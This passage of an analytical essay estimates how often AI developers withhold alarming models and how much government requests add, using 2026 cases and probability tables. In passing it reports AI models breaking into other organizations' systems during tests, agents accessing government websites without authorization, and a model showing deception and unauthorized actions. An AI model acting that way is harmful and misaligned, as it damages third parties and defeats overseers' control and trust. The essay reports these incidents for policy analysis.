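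The timing of the GPT-6.1 delay announcement fits the idea that OpenAI feared a government reaction. It came the day before AI executives were due to meet Trump at the White House, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was expected to attend. OpenAI might have preferred to choose a delay itself before the meeting. But its annual conference for software developers was on the same day as the meeting, which gave it another reason to announce the delay when it did. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the delay first, so its report may have influenced the date too. OpenAI may also have decided on the delay before anyone had arranged the meeting.

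A delay may not have pleased Trump. That month he rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A developer that wanted to please Trump had some reason to launch quickly, but one that feared another order like June's had a reason to wait, especially since OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without authorization.

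All the decisions of late 2026 followed both the June order and a series of accidents. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists cases disclosed between July and September in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into other organizations' systems. These accidents would have made a cautious company more careful even without government intervention. They also gave officials more reason to intervene, so the timing doesn't show whether the companies were responding to the accidents or to the government. Amodei denied that any incident had prompted the delay in pretraining, but his denial didn't cover the release pause, which he attributed to filters that fell short of Anthropic's standard.

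Future laws could affect release decisions as much as past orders. Amodei described Anthropic's actions as first steps towards following a legal framework that the essay proposed for the whole industry. Johnson notes that the essay appeared less than a month after midterm elections in which many voters turned against AI companies, and that the leader of the incoming Democratic majority had promised to regulate AI. Holding back models might help Anthropic influence future laws or prepare to comply with them.

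Commercial motives mostly favor launching early. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and that each new capability could help justify their plans to investors. Alberto mentions the opposite suspicion, that calls for a slowdown were marketing ahead of Anthropic's share sale. The November announcement does not fit that suspicion well, because Anthropic disclosed the "costly delays" eleven days after its shares began trading.

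Caution can still benefit a company in the long run. Amodei wrote that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that competitors became more interested in the practice once they heard this. If so, delaying a release loses the company sales now but helps it hire researchers later.

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi accepted that the decisions Amodei listed, including the delay of Mythos, had cost the company a good deal. But thezvi thought other legitimate considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them, in ways not always obvious to the public. The post doesn't name those considerations, so it does little to explain any one case. Someone with access to the companies' records could check whether the GPT-6.1 test results came before the White House invitation, and whether anyone discussing the results mentioned the government.

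### A rough value for p2

For an ordinary model, p2 is low. GovAI counted 375 releases by four developers up to May 2026. Even counting a few specialized models that OpenAI offered only to selected organizations, the releases known to have been withheld for safety reasons amount to perhaps one or two in a hundred. This estimate excludes short delays that companies never announced. The chance that a launch slips by two weeks for any reason must be much higher.

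Officials ask about alarming models, though, so the low figure is the wrong baseline for their requests. A better one would come from launches where the developer knew of a serious warning sign and nobody publicly asked it to wait. The following list for 2026 is short and depends on judgment:

| Model | Warning sign | Did the developer hold it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Exceptional skill at hacking | Yes |
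| Meta's Muse | A Muse model broke into a company during a test | No, in the United States |
| GPT-6 Astra | Testers couldn't tell whether it was safe | No |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and unauthorized actions | Yes |
| Anthropic's new frontier models in November | Filters below the company's standard | Yes |

Developers held back releases in three of the five cases. If every value of p2 from 0 to 1 is treated as equally likely before counting these cases, the average estimate is 0.57, with a 90% chance that the true value is between 0.27 and 0.85. This calculation wrongly treats the five cases as independent draws from the same process. Four came after the June order, Anthropic and OpenAI account for two each, and Anthropic's November models count as one case although there may be several.

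The list probably overstates how often developers hold back, because companies have reason to announce cautious decisions and keep quiet about warnings they ignored. Google, for example, disclosed only in September, after questions from the *Wall Street Journal*, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during tests in May. If developers usually launch when such warnings stay secret, the true p2 is lower than the list suggests. But developers may also quietly postpone models the public has never heard of, and those cases would raise p2.

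p2 is the chance that a developer would delay a model's launch or restrict access at first. For an alarming model in late 2026, a reasonable guess is around 0.5, and anything from 0.25 to 0.75 would be unsurprising. This estimate doesn't apply to narrower demands, such as letting officials approve individual customers, which no developer is known to have done by itself. The length of the delay matters too, since a company that would wait two weeks on its own might refuse to wait four months.

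### How the baseline limits M

M is p1 − p2, and p1 can't exceed 1, so M can't exceed 1 − p2. If developers would hold back half of all alarming models anyway, even a government that every company obeys has an M of at most 0.5 over whether to release them.

Suppose that a developer agrees to a government request with a probability of 0.9 and that requests never backfire. M and the probability of necessity then depend on the baseline as follows:

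| p2 | M | Share of delays after a request that would not have happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.85 | 94% |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 44% |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | 17% |

With these figures, a request to delay an ordinary model has more than five times the effect of the same request about a model that the developer would probably have held back anyway. Officials who request delays only for the most alarming models may therefore see many delays, most of which would have happened without a request.

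If developers became more cautious because of the June order, p2 already includes some government influence. Suppose the chance of holding back an alarming model was 0.3 before the order and 0.5 after it, and a new request raises it to 0.9. The request then has an M of 0.4, but the order and the request together raised the chance by 0.6, so a study of the request alone would miss a third of the government's effect. Cases from before June 2026 could supply the lower baseline, but the only recent one is Mythos Preview.
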